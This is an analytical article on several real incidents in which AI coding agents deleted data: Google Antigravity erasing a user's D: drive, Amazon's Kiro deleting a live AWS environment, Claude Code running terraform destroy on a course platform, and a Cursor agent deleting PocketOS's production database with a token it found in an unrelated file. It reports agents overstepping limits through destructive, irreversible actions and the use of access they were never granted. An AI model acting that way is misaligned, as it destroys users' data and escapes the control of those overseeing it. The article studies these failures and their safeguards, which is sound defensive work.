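How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) describes the user, who goes by Tassos M., as a photographer and graphic designer who wanted a program for rating photos and sorting them into folders. While fixing a problem with the app, he needed to restart its server, the program that runs the app for testing. According to Landymore's *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, the agent told him that they had to delete the cache first, and he had it do so.

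A cache holds files that a program can make again. This one was probably a folder such as ".vite", where a common tool for building web apps keeps prepared copies of code. Losing it usually only makes the next start slower, so Tassos had agreed to a deletion that needed no backup.

He then found the whole drive empty. When he asked whether he had given permission to erase it, the agent replied that he "absolutely did not" and that the command for clearing the cache "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive".

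Tassos published screenshots and an 11-minute video, so the evidence that the drive was empty is stronger than the evidence of what emptied it. Press reports about the command are based on the agent's later reading of its own logs.

### The command, part by part

The reported command was `rmdir /s /q d:\`. By itself, `rmdir` ("remove directory") deletes a folder only if it is empty. The `/s` flag makes it also delete all the files and subfolders in the folder, and `/q` ("quiet") turns off the confirmation prompt that Windows normally shows with `/s`. The path `d:\` is the root of the drive, the folder that contains all the others.

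Like other command-line deletions, *rmdir* skips the Recycle Bin with or without "/q". How-To Geek wrongly writes that the flag causes this, and TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* wrongly blames the flag for ruling out recovery. Without it, *rmdir* would have asked for confirmation once, and the agent could perhaps have answered the prompt itself.

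The command deleted the contents of the partition (the section of the disk that Windows shows as D:) but not the partition itself, although some reports say it did. Recovery software could therefore still search the drive.

### How the target became the root

How-To Geek attributes the wrong target to a "path parsing error", meaning that some program misread the folder's location. This repeats the agent's explanation and does not identify the program or what it misread. The model may instead have written the wrong path.

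Some commenters blamed a folder name that contained a space and wasn't in quotation marks, but this would explain the erased drive only if the space came directly after `d:\`. Without quotation marks, Windows treats a space as the end of one path and the start of the next. Given `d:\photo app\.vite`, *rmdir* would therefore try to delete `d:\photo`, not the root of the drive.

The fault suspected in Gupta's case is a better explanation. In that case, an extra backslash before a quoted path may have made Windows start from the root of the drive. If that happened here while the agent was working on D:, *rmdir* could have received a lone backslash as its target, which means the root of the current drive. The agent might later have written this out as "d:\". This too is a guess, and only Antigravity's original logs could confirm or rule it out.

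### Turbo mode

Antigravity had a setting that controlled when the agent could run terminal commands without asking. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* lists three options. With "Off", the agent asked before every command except those on the user's allow list. With "Auto", the agent decided when to ask. With "Turbo", every command ran immediately unless it matched the user's deny list.

PiunikaWeb reports that Tassos was using Turbo mode, and he blames it in the title of his video. How-To Geek cites a commenter who could reproduce the deletion only in that mode. According to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, the default was Auto, so Tassos had probably chosen Turbo himself.

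Even in Turbo mode, adding *rmdir* to the list of forbidden commands should have stopped the deletion. But users have to know a command is dangerous before they can forbid it, and Tassos was a casual developer trying out a new product.

### What a prompt or a boundary would have changed

If the agent had needed approval to run the command, and if the reported command is accurate, Tassos would have seen `rmdir /s /q d:\` before it ran. As a designer, he might not have known what `rmdir` does, but he would probably have spotted the error in the last three characters, because `d:\` was the drive that held his photos. If an extra backslash was the cause, however, the prompt might have shown the correct path, as it might have in Gupta's case.

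Auto mode would have offered less certain protection because it relied on a model's judgement. Agentpedia describes an internal classifier that let through commands it rated safe and held back ones such as `rm -rf`, the Unix counterpart of this deletion. The classifier would probably have held back `rmdir` too.

Limiting the agent to the project folder works even if nobody notices the error. Google's documentation seemed to describe such a limit, with the agent able by default to reach only the project's files and Antigravity's own data folder. Tassos said nobody had asked him for access to the whole drive. Unless he had unknowingly turned the limit off, it evidently did not cover terminal commands. It may have applied only to the agent's built-in tools for viewing and editing files.

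A sandbox would have applied the limit to terminal commands as well. Google later added one in which, according to Agentpedia, the operating system blocks changes everywhere except the project folder and a few system locations. With that sandbox, the same mistake would have left the rest of the drive intact. It could still have destroyed the project, because *rmdir* works through every folder under the root, including the project folder, where the sandbox allows changes.

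### Recovery software and the second drive

After the deletion, the agent suggested recovery software and "possibly hiring a professional". Tassos tried the recovery program Recuva. TechRadar writes that nothing worked, while How-To Geek says Recuva could not salvage most of the media files. The reports do not explain why. If D: was on a solid-state drive, the drive may have cleared the space the files had occupied soon after the deletion.

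Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* concludes that the contents seem to be "gone forever", and Tassos told the agent that he had lost everything. PiunikaWeb reports that he had most of his work on another drive, so he could have lost every file on D: and still had earlier copies of most of them. It is unclear what he had not copied and how long he took to restore the rest. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive*, an AI-generated entry, records "irreversible data loss" without mentioning the backup, so it probably overstates the loss.

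Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, a 2026 tutorial, shows a button in the chat that undoes the agent's changes back to a chosen point. No report describes Tassos restoring anything with such a feature, and he probably could not have, because undoing a deletion requires a copy made beforehand. An editor can easily save each file its agent is about to edit, but it is unlikely to copy a drive full of photos before clearing a cache.

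A product's recovery feature can restore only what the product has recorded. Replit's records included the database and its history. Antigravity works on the user's own disk, and no underlying system was saving copies of the photos.

A separate backup covers whatever its owner chose to copy, and it works the same way whether an agent, a thief or a failed disk caused the loss. However, it restores files only as they were when last copied. If Tassos had last copied his files on Sunday 23 November, he would have lost four days of work on the following Thursday. An undo button, where it works, can restore files as they were just before the mistake.

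The reported command named only D:, so a copy on any other drive would have survived, even if that drive was plugged into the same computer. A backup folder on D: would have been deleted with the originals. But in Turbo mode the agent could have run a command against a second connected drive just as easily, so a disk that is unplugged between backups is safer.

### The user's share and Google's

Reddit users criticised Tassos for running Turbo mode, and some said he should have kept backups or confined the agent to a container, an isolated environment with access only to chosen files. He accepted part of the blame, writing under his video that "Trusting the AI blindly was my mistake". But he also held Google responsible for offering the mode, arguing that "the only option should be OFF" if there was any chance of such an error.

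Tassos pointed out that the setup process had never suggested the safeguards his critics had in mind. Google advertised Antigravity as "built for user trust" and named hobbyists among its intended users, which makes it harder to expect them to know about containers. Its documentation also gave even careful readers reason to think the rest of the drive was off limits to the agent. Tassos took a risk by choosing Turbo mode, but he could not easily have known how large it was.

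Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating. The AI Incident Database's entry, opened four months later on 28 March 2026, includes no result from the investigation.

### Changes to the defaults

Google has since made the default settings stricter, though there is no evidence that this incident was the reason. New users now also see stricter advice during setup. *Google Antigravity*, a guide based on Google's tutorial, marks the "review-driven development" option as recommended. With this option, the agent asks before running commands. Google also tells beginners to pick it in its tutorial.

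When Google introduced the sandbox, it was off by default and worked only on macOS, according to DeepakNess in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*. DeepakNess welcomed it but later switched it off because it kept prompting him to run the same repair command. The sandbox also caused problems on Windows, the system Tassos used. In the forum thread *Error executing cascade step*, several users report that from version 1.21.6 the agent could not run any commands because "sandboxing is not supported on Windows".

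By October 2026, according to Agentpedia, Antigravity had four presets. In "Default", the agent can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, but must ask before running anything outside it. On Windows, the sandbox for Antigravity's command-line version requires Windows 11 24H2 with the August 2026 update or later. Turbo is still available, with no sandbox and access to the entire file system. Someone who selects it is about as exposed as Tassos was, unless they have written rules that forbid particular commands.

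### Later reports of erased drives

Other users have described similar losses on Google's developer forum. Nobody has confirmed these accounts, and they are weaker evidence than Tassos's video.

*CRITICAL BUG* reports that on 21 July 2026 the agent erased an entire C: drive, including Windows, after being told to delete some working folders. The agent's apology, as posted in the thread, gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`. A misread quotation mark could produce that lone backslash, which lends the explanation some support if the post is genuine. The poster first blames commands that ran automatically, but later describes growing used to clicking "approve", so it is unclear whether an approval prompt appeared.

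In the first post, the user described decades of files as unrecoverable. By a later post, the user had recovered most of them from cloud storage, where they had been syncing all along. As with Tassos, the copies existed because of the user's own habits. Syncing is less dependable than a backup because, like replication, it can delete the copy too. Even with copies of the documents, the user had to reinstall Windows and spend days on repairs.

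In *Antigravity Delete My C*, another user claims to have lost a C: drive twice. After the first loss, the recovery program PhotoRec returned about 500,000 files without their names, in 300 folders. The drive had held the seed phrases (lists of words that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet) for 0.4 bitcoin and 3,200 XRP. They may have been among the recovered files, but the user gave up looking.

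## Amazon's Kiro tool and the AWS outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud spending stopped working in mainland China. Amazon's engineers had been using Kiro, the company's own coding agent, on the live system, and the agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt it. Nobody has reported any lost data, but customers went without the service for hours, which even a complete recovery could not undo.

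### What happened, and who confirms it

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The environment was presumably the servers, settings and connections that the service ran on.

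Amazon confirmed part of this on 20 February. Its spokesperson told Reuters reporters Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh that the event had interrupted "a single service used for cost management" in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The service was Cost Explorer. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so AWS accepts that they were involved. Both sides agree on the month, the service, the country and the use of Kiro.

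The deletion and the 13-hour figure come only from the newspaper's sources. In a public rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not give its length. It sharply disputed other claims in the article but did not mention the deletion or the 13-hour figure, which is weak evidence that both are right. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* also gives about 13 hours but qualifies the figure with "reportedly," so it adds no independent confirmation. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem that could settle these points. Without it, outsiders can't tell which command Kiro ran or how the engineers restored the service.

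The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company does not deny that it happened.

### How many customers lost the service

Amazon stressed that the outage affected only one of its 39 regions, but that probably understates its reach within China. When AWS introduced its cost tools there, it announced that they ran from Ningxia and that customers in both Chinese regions, Beijing and Ningxia, could use them (AWS, 2020). AWS's *Using the Amazon Cost Explorer API* also gives only one address in China for programs that request cost data, which is in Ningxia.

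If the service still worked this way in December 2025, the affected region was probably Ningxia, and customers in Beijing would also have lost Cost Explorer. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, also writes that the outage took down Cost Explorer for all of AWS's Chinese operation. The outage still affected only one reporting tool in one country, and customers' own websites and databases kept running.

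### Deleting and rebuilding a system from a file

Engineers often describe a cloud system in a file instead of setting it up by hand. Amazon's tool for this is CloudFormation. DeBrie explains in *Understanding CloudFormation Updates* that an engineer lists the desired servers, databases and settings, and CloudFormation creates them. To change the system, the engineer edits the file and resubmits it. CloudFormation compares it with the previous version and updates whatever differs.

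Some updates leave a server or database running, some interrupt it, and some require CloudFormation to replace it. Users may not notice a replacement. AWS says CloudFormation usually creates the new server or database and redirects the rest of the system to it before deleting the old one.

Deleting the old environment before building its replacement guarantees an outage that lasts at least as long as the build. The outage can last longer because a rebuilt component gets a new identifier, and outside programs that still use the old one can't find it. The engineers may also have changed settings by hand over the years without adding them to the file that defines the environment, and must then work out what is missing. Amazon has not explained what took the time in this case.

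Quinn writes that Kiro carried out a CloudFormation "teardown-and-replace", but he gives no source for this detail. Rebuilding from scratch is a reasonable way to repair a development environment, because it clears accumulated faults and no customers depend on the environment. An agent could easily take the same approach in production, though there is no public evidence of why Kiro chose it.

A rebuild restores only what is in the file. The file might specify a database's type and size, but it doesn't contain the customer records added later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, describes a case in which a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent edited the app's files for Terraform, a tool similar to CloudFormation, in a way that recreated the directory of user accounts. According to the developer,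 this destroyed the existing user data. The agent then proposed another change that would have deleted the directory again.

CloudFormation can prevent such a loss, but someone has to configure it to do so, because by default it deletes the old component after replacing it. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes a setting that makes CloudFormation keep the old component or, for some types, back it up. In its instructions for renaming components, AWS warns that replacing some of them can lose data "without proper backup". The sample database in those instructions has its backup retention set to zero days.

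Cost Explorer probably avoided this problem because it displays usage records that other AWS systems collect, so a rebuilt version could read the same records. Amazon said the event did not affect its storage or database services, but that refers to products customers rent, so Cost Explorer could still have lost some data of its own.

### The hours without service

The Kiro outage shows why AWS's *REL13-BP01 Define recovery objectives for downtime and data loss* treats downtime and data loss separately. Apparently no data was lost, but the service was down for 13 hours, if the newspaper's sources are right. More frequent backups would not have reduced either. A standby copy of the service could have shortened the outage, provided that Kiro couldn't delete it too.

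The harm an outage does depends on what people needed to do while it lasted. Suppose a customer has left servers running by mistake, at a total of $50 an hour, and would have noticed the charge in Cost Explorer just as the outage began. Noticing it 13 hours later instead costs the customer $650. Once restored, Cost Explorer shows the charge correctly, but the customer still owes the money.

Most customers can check their spending a day late without any such loss. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. This suggests the harm was small, although people who find a reporting page down may try again later instead of contacting Amazon.

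### User error or the agent's decision

The newspaper's sources blamed both the agent's choice and the engineers' failure to supervise it. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the agent's work did not go through the approval usually required for a human engineer's work.

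Amazon attributes the outage to "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls". It told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. Kiro used the engineer's role, so it could do anything the role allowed. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

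These accounts are compatible. The agent decided to attempt the deletion, and its broad role made the deletion possible. AWS would have blocked the command if the role had been narrower. But an engineer with the same broad role might never have tried to fix a live service by deleting it, so Amazon's argument doesn't show that the agent made no difference.

Amazon also points out that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. CRN concludes from this that the AI did not bypass its human engineers, but the evidence does not establish that, because Kiro may not have been using the default setting that day. Either somebody approved the deletion, or somebody had let Kiro act without asking. The phrase "without intervention" suggests the second, but Amazon has not said which it was.

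Both sides have a stake in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't judge how much each of them saw.

### Peer review

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not define "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by an agent.

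The protection from peer review also depends on what the colleague has to approve. A colleague who approves only the engineer's access to production does so before the agent has decided what to do, and might approve it for a routine repair without ever seeing the plan to delete the environment. Requiring approval for each change would put that plan under review while the service was still running. A correctly limited role would have blocked the deletion even if the reviewer had missed it. Amazon presumably corrected the role, though it has not said so.

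Quinn objects that Amazon is relying on more human review while laying off thousands of employees. More review also fits awkwardly with how Amazon now promotes Kiro. In August 2026 it released Kiro Crew, an open-source system for running several Kiro agents at once. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026), the agents can investigate incidents and carry out migrations "without active supervision". Nobody answers a prompt at each step, so the limits on an unattended agent have to come mainly from its permissions and any review before its changes reach production.

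### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers could not check out or see their account information and product prices for about six hours. There is no evidence that Kiro was involved in these outages or that an agent deleted anything, so they do not corroborate the newspaper's account of the December outage.

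The dispute, however, followed a similar course. Before a meeting about the outages, Amazon staff prepared a document that the press later obtained. Fortune (2026) quotes its references to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (meaning that one change broke a lot) and to "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits CNBC with reporting the removal, while Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions.

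Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the tool supplied the advice. Amazon's claim that its systems let one mistake spread too far is more convincing. The company also says that AWS was not involved, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

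The document and the denial cover different periods, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Roytburg reports that the document described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's count covers only about a week of incidents. There could have been several AI-assisted failures over the longer period and only one in that week.

Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, internal documents describe a temporary programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. Both can be true if the extra checks apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

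An outage at a shop is harder to make up for than one at a cost-reporting tool, because customers who can't buy something may buy it elsewhere. Some of the shoppers who couldn't check out on 5 March presumably came back once the site worked again. Those who didn't come back never placed their orders, so there was nothing to restore from a backup.

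## Claude Code and the DataTalks.Club platform, February 2026

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live platform that DataTalks.Club uses to run its free online courses. The deletion included the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its nightly snapshots. Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club and manages its servers alone, saw the agent run the command and did not stop it. AWS still had a copy that he couldn't see, and the platform was back online about a day later.

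Nearly all the evidence comes from Grigorev, who published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, within two weeks of the deletion and later gave an interview. The two accounts differ in small ways but agree on the main events. They are more believable because they embarrass Grigorev, who teaches the tool that deleted the database.

### What Terraform's state file does

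That tool was Terraform, which, like Amazon's CloudFormation, builds a cloud system from a file that describes it. The description doesn't record which of the servers and databases in an AWS account Terraform has already built, so Terraform keeps that record in a second file, called the state. *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, gives the example of a server called "foo" in the description. The state records that "foo" is the real server with the identifier i-abcd1234.

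`terraform plan` compares the description with the state and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state. Terraform checks the recorded resources against the real ones, but it does not search the account for resources missing from the state.

Suppose the description lists a network, a server and a database, and all three are running. With a state file that lists all three, `plan` proposes no changes and `destroy` deletes them all. With an empty state file, `plan` proposes to create all three again, and `destroy` deletes nothing. If someone creates the duplicates, the new state file lists only those, and `destroy` removes only those. If someone later restores the old state file, running `destroy` in the same folder deletes the originals.

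By default, Terraform keeps its state in a file on the computer where it runs. HashiCorp's *State* warns that users can lose the file this way and recommends storing the state remotely.

### From a new laptop to a destroy command

Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He decided to add it to the course platform's Terraform setup so that the two could share a private network and a bastion host, the server administrators use to enter that network. Claude advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it to save "maybe $5-10 per month".

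Claude's advice to use a separate Terraform project would probably have prevented the loss. That project would have had its own state file, so a destroy command run there could not have deleted the course platform.

Grigorev had recently changed computers. He assumed that the state was in S3, Amazon's file storage service, but it was on his old machine. At about 10 p.m. he had Claude run `plan` and then `apply`. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had started Claude in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it was already creating them when he noticed. By the time he stopped it, Claude had created some duplicates.

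He told Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him a list first. This method was slow, but it did not depend on the state file because each command named the resource to delete.

Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev did not notice that the old state file had replaced the new one.

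Claude still had not managed to delete some of the duplicates, and it said it would run `terraform destroy` instead. It reasoned that Terraform had created these resources, so removing them through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev also found this logical, and it would have been sound before the old state file replaced the newer one. With the old file in place, the command deleted the live database, the network, the load balancers, the bastion host and the cluster that ran the application. It also deleted the development version, which was in the same state file. Any remaining duplicates probably survived, because the old file did not list them.

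Nolan traces the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". The missing state file did begin the sequence of events, but by itself it could only make Terraform create duplicate resources. Terraform could delete the live platform only after the old state file was back in place.

Normally `terraform destroy` lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". The prompt, which HashiCorp reproduces in *Manage AWS RDS instances*, includes the warning "There is no undo." In his timeline, Grigorev mentions an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips this step. If he had read the list, many of the names might have looked right, because the duplicates and the originals came from the same description. The number of items would have been a better clue, because few duplicates should have been left by then.

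### Why the snapshots went with the database

Grigorev did not panic at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. But when he looked in the AWS console, he found no snapshots. The event log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but clicking on the entry did not bring up the snapshot. He told Rootly he had not known that deleting a managed database also deletes its backups.

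According to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference page for the deletion request, AWS by default takes and keeps a final snapshot, then immediately deletes the automated backups. AWS added an option to keep the automated backups in November 2018, and its *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) presented the option as protection against accidental deletion. AWS's documentation is inconsistent, however, since AWS writes on a help page that its database service "keeps the instance's automated backups" after a deletion.

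Terraform's own setting for this also deletes the automated backups by default. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer at the software company GitLab calls this default surprising and proposes changing it in GitLab's own setup. The engineer expected it to hurt people "in the worst way at the worst time", when they thought they had backups.

With the default settings, Grigorev would still have had the final snapshot, but Terraform users often turn it off. AWS requires a name for the final snapshot, so a deletion request that neither gives one nor skips the snapshot should fail, which is a nuisance for anyone who creates and destroys test databases. HashiCorp's own tutorial skips the snapshot. So did a ready-made Terraform module described in *prevent deletion of my rds instance created by modules* (Pavan K, 2018). Pavan K's team had lost a production database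 when someone applied the wrong change.

AWS support told Grigorev that the request clearly specified deleting everything. His configuration therefore almost certainly skipped the final snapshot, though he doesn't explain who chose that setting or why.

The nightly snapshots could have repaired a bad edit to the data, such as an emptied table, but the command that deleted the database also deleted the snapshots. Two months later, an agent similarly deleted PocketOS's backups when it deleted the volume that held them.

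Keeping the automated backups might not have given Grigorev much time to recover the data. AWS lets retained backups expire on their original schedule. Grigorev doesn't give his retention window, but AWS's *CreateDBInstance* lists a default of one day for databases created through the API. With that setting, a snapshot from 2 a.m. on 26 February would have expired at about 2 a.m. on 27 February, three hours after the deletion.

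### A day of waiting

Grigorev's support plan did not let him report a technical fault, so around midnight he upgraded to a more expensive one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied within 40 minutes and confirmed that AWS still had a snapshot. An engineer spent up to an hour on a call with him trying to recover it, then passed the problem to an internal team.

While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly with Terraform, merging several load balancers into one. A rebuild of this kind does not restore data, so the students' work was still missing.

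The snapshot appeared in his console at about 10 p.m. on 27 February, and he created a new database from it. One table, `courses_answer`, contained 1,943,200 rows, and he could see all the homework assignments on the site again.

For almost all of the outage, Grigorev was waiting for AWS to release the snapshot. In the restore tests he has run since, creating a database from a backup takes 20 to 30 minutes. If the snapshot had been visible at 11 p.m. on the first night, he could probably have restored the platform before morning.

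Grigorev writes that AWS "restored everything", but the latest submissions may be missing. If AWS recovered the snapshot from 2 a.m. on 26 February, it lacked any data from the 21 hours before the deletion. A log of later changes could have supplied that data, but he mentions only a snapshot. He doesn't say when AWS took it, and the row count can't show whether anything is missing without a count from before the deletion. Students on the data engineering course were working through their final modules, so some may well have submitted homework that day.

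Grigorev had begun to plan how he might recover the current course's records without the snapshot. For the older courses, he writes, "it would have been a permanent loss".

### Whether the hidden copy was a backup

AWS's hidden snapshot probably counts as a backup in the broad sense of any copy kept so that data can be restored, since AWS presumably holds such copies for customers who delete something by mistake. But Grigorev could not have included it in a recovery plan, because he did not know that it existed or when it would expire, and he could not test it or start the restoration himself.

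AWS also gave him little reason to expect a recovery. Its reference page states that the automated backups of a deleted database "can't be recovered". *I accidentally deleted my Amazon RDS for MySQL instance*, AWS's advice from 2021, directs customers to their own snapshots. AWS now mentions the possible six-day recovery in its deletion guide, but omits that line from the edition for China.

Other customers can't assume they would be as lucky. In *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform*, a question on AWS's help forum, a user describes deleting a production database in 2025 with an automatically approved Terraform command. No agent was involved. The user had no final snapshot, and automated backups were apparently off. The only surviving copy was a four-month-old manual snapshot. Someone replied that AWS had no hidden backups to offer, which was probably right in this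 case because AWS would have had no recent automated snapshot to retain. Grigorev's automated backups were on, so there was a recent snapshot for AWS to find.

The hidden snapshot is better described as a soft delete on the provider's side. It saved Grigorev's data, but a recovery plan should not rely on it. He had planned to restore from the nightly snapshots, but the destroy command had removed them from his account.

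### The repairs

Grigorev began making changes while still waiting for AWS. He now exports the database to files in S3 every night. These files are independent of the database and Terraform's state, so another `terraform destroy` would not delete them. He also turned on versioning, so S3 keeps the earlier version when someone deletes or overwrites a file.

He had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups, so he automated a test. At about 3 a.m. each day, a program creates a new database from the 2 a.m. backup and counts the rows in one table to check that the data is readable. It then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy.

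Such a test would not have revealed the problem, because the nightly snapshots would have restored correctly while the original database existed. To find the fault, Grigorev would have had to destroy a trial database with Terraform and then look for its snapshots. The row count is also a weak check, because a table missing half its rows would pass unless he compared the count with an earlier one.

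The test is useful mainly because it leaves behind a complete copy of the database, which Terraform did not create and would not delete. If the platform disappeared at 11 p.m. again, he could start that copy and point the site to it without asking AWS for help. He would still lose the data from the 21 hours since the backup.

He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would delete the protected database, so the destroy command would have stopped before deleting anything. AWS's setting blocks the deletion request itself, whichever program sends it. If the AWS setting had been on during the 26 February incident, Terraform might still have removed the servers around the database, but the data and its snapshots would have survived.

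AWS announced deletion protection for RDS databases in *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), more than seven years before this incident, but leaves it off by default for databases that a program such as Terraform creates. A program's deletion request also skips the console's last check, which requires a person to type "delete me". Deletion protection would probably have stopped this deletion, since Claude was trying to remove duplicates and had no reason to disable the protection.

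Now that Terraform's state is in S3, a new laptop reads the same record as the old one, so Terraform will not try to build the platform a second time, which is how the incident began. But moving the state doesn't limit what a destroy command can delete. The user who lost four months of data already kept the state in S3, but in a single file for development, testing and production. Grigorev has since given the new website its own Terraform project, as Claude had suggested at the start.

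His last change was to stop Claude from running commands or writing files when he uses Terraform. Claude can help prepare a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself. This restores the check he skipped when he let `terraform destroy` go ahead, and it fits his view that he, not Claude, was to blame. The check depends on him reading every plan carefully, and he told Rootly that he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.

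When he wrote the post-mortem, Grigorev was considering separate AWS accounts for the new project's development and production systems. By the interview he had decided to keep one account, because more would be too much work for one person. He recommends full separation for anything serious, since a capable agent that finds one command blocked can often get the same result another way. In his single AWS account, someone with full permissions could still turn off the deletion protection and then delete the database, the test copy and the files in S3.

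## Cursor, Railway and the PocketOS database, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The database's backups disappeared with it, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. About two days after the deletion, its hosting provider, Railway, recovered the newer data from a copy that PocketOS could not see, much as AWS had done for Grigorev.

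PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, while he was still waiting for an answer from Railway. Railway's side comes mainly from *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote a few days later. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on what the agent did but differ over how Railway's tokens worked and who should have prevented the loss. Both sides had reasons to protect themselves, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its service to people who use agents.

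### From the test environment to the live database

Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service such as a database.

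To do that, the agent needed an access token. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which according to Crane took nine seconds.

It is less clear how a task in staging came to destroy production data. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical article about the incident, argues that a model can't explain its own reasoning and only produces plausible text when asked to. That is a good reason not to treat the agent's account as evidence of why it acted.

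The technical part of the agent's answer fits how Railway organises storage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The request Crane published identified a volume but no environment. If staging and production each had an instance of the same volume, the request probably deleted both.

### A token made for domain names

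Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete a production volume, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He considered every Railway token "effectively root", with unrestricted access.

Abdelwahab, however, says Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the job required.

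Crane was therefore wrong that customers could not limit a token to one environment, but right that they could not limit it to certain operations, which was the limit he most needed. The Daily WTF created a Railway token and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within its environment. A token confined to staging would have stopped the agent from touching production. But to change the live site's domains, Crane needed a production token, which could also delete the production database. Railway had finer permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, but not for ordinary tokens.

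Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, whatever permissions the token had. According to the podcast episode *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault*, the token was in a plain text file. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Crane did not intend to give the agent access, but leaving the token in a file it could read had the same effect.

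### Backups in the volume they protected

Railway lets customers schedule backups of a volume. According to Railway's *Backups*, it keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. A customer who chose all three schedules would have about a dozen backups to restore from. But the page lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so a customer couldn't use them to recover from a wipe.

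Crane says that Railway stored the backups in the volume itself. The Daily WTF doubts that this was literally true, but it is close to the truth because the backups are copy-on-write snapshots, which share unchanged data with the original, as Neon's branches do. If a database has 1,000 blocks of data and 10 of them change after a snapshot, the snapshot keeps the old versions of those 10 and shares the other 990 with the live database. This makes frequent backups cheap, and Railway charges only for the data that no other snapshot or volume uses.

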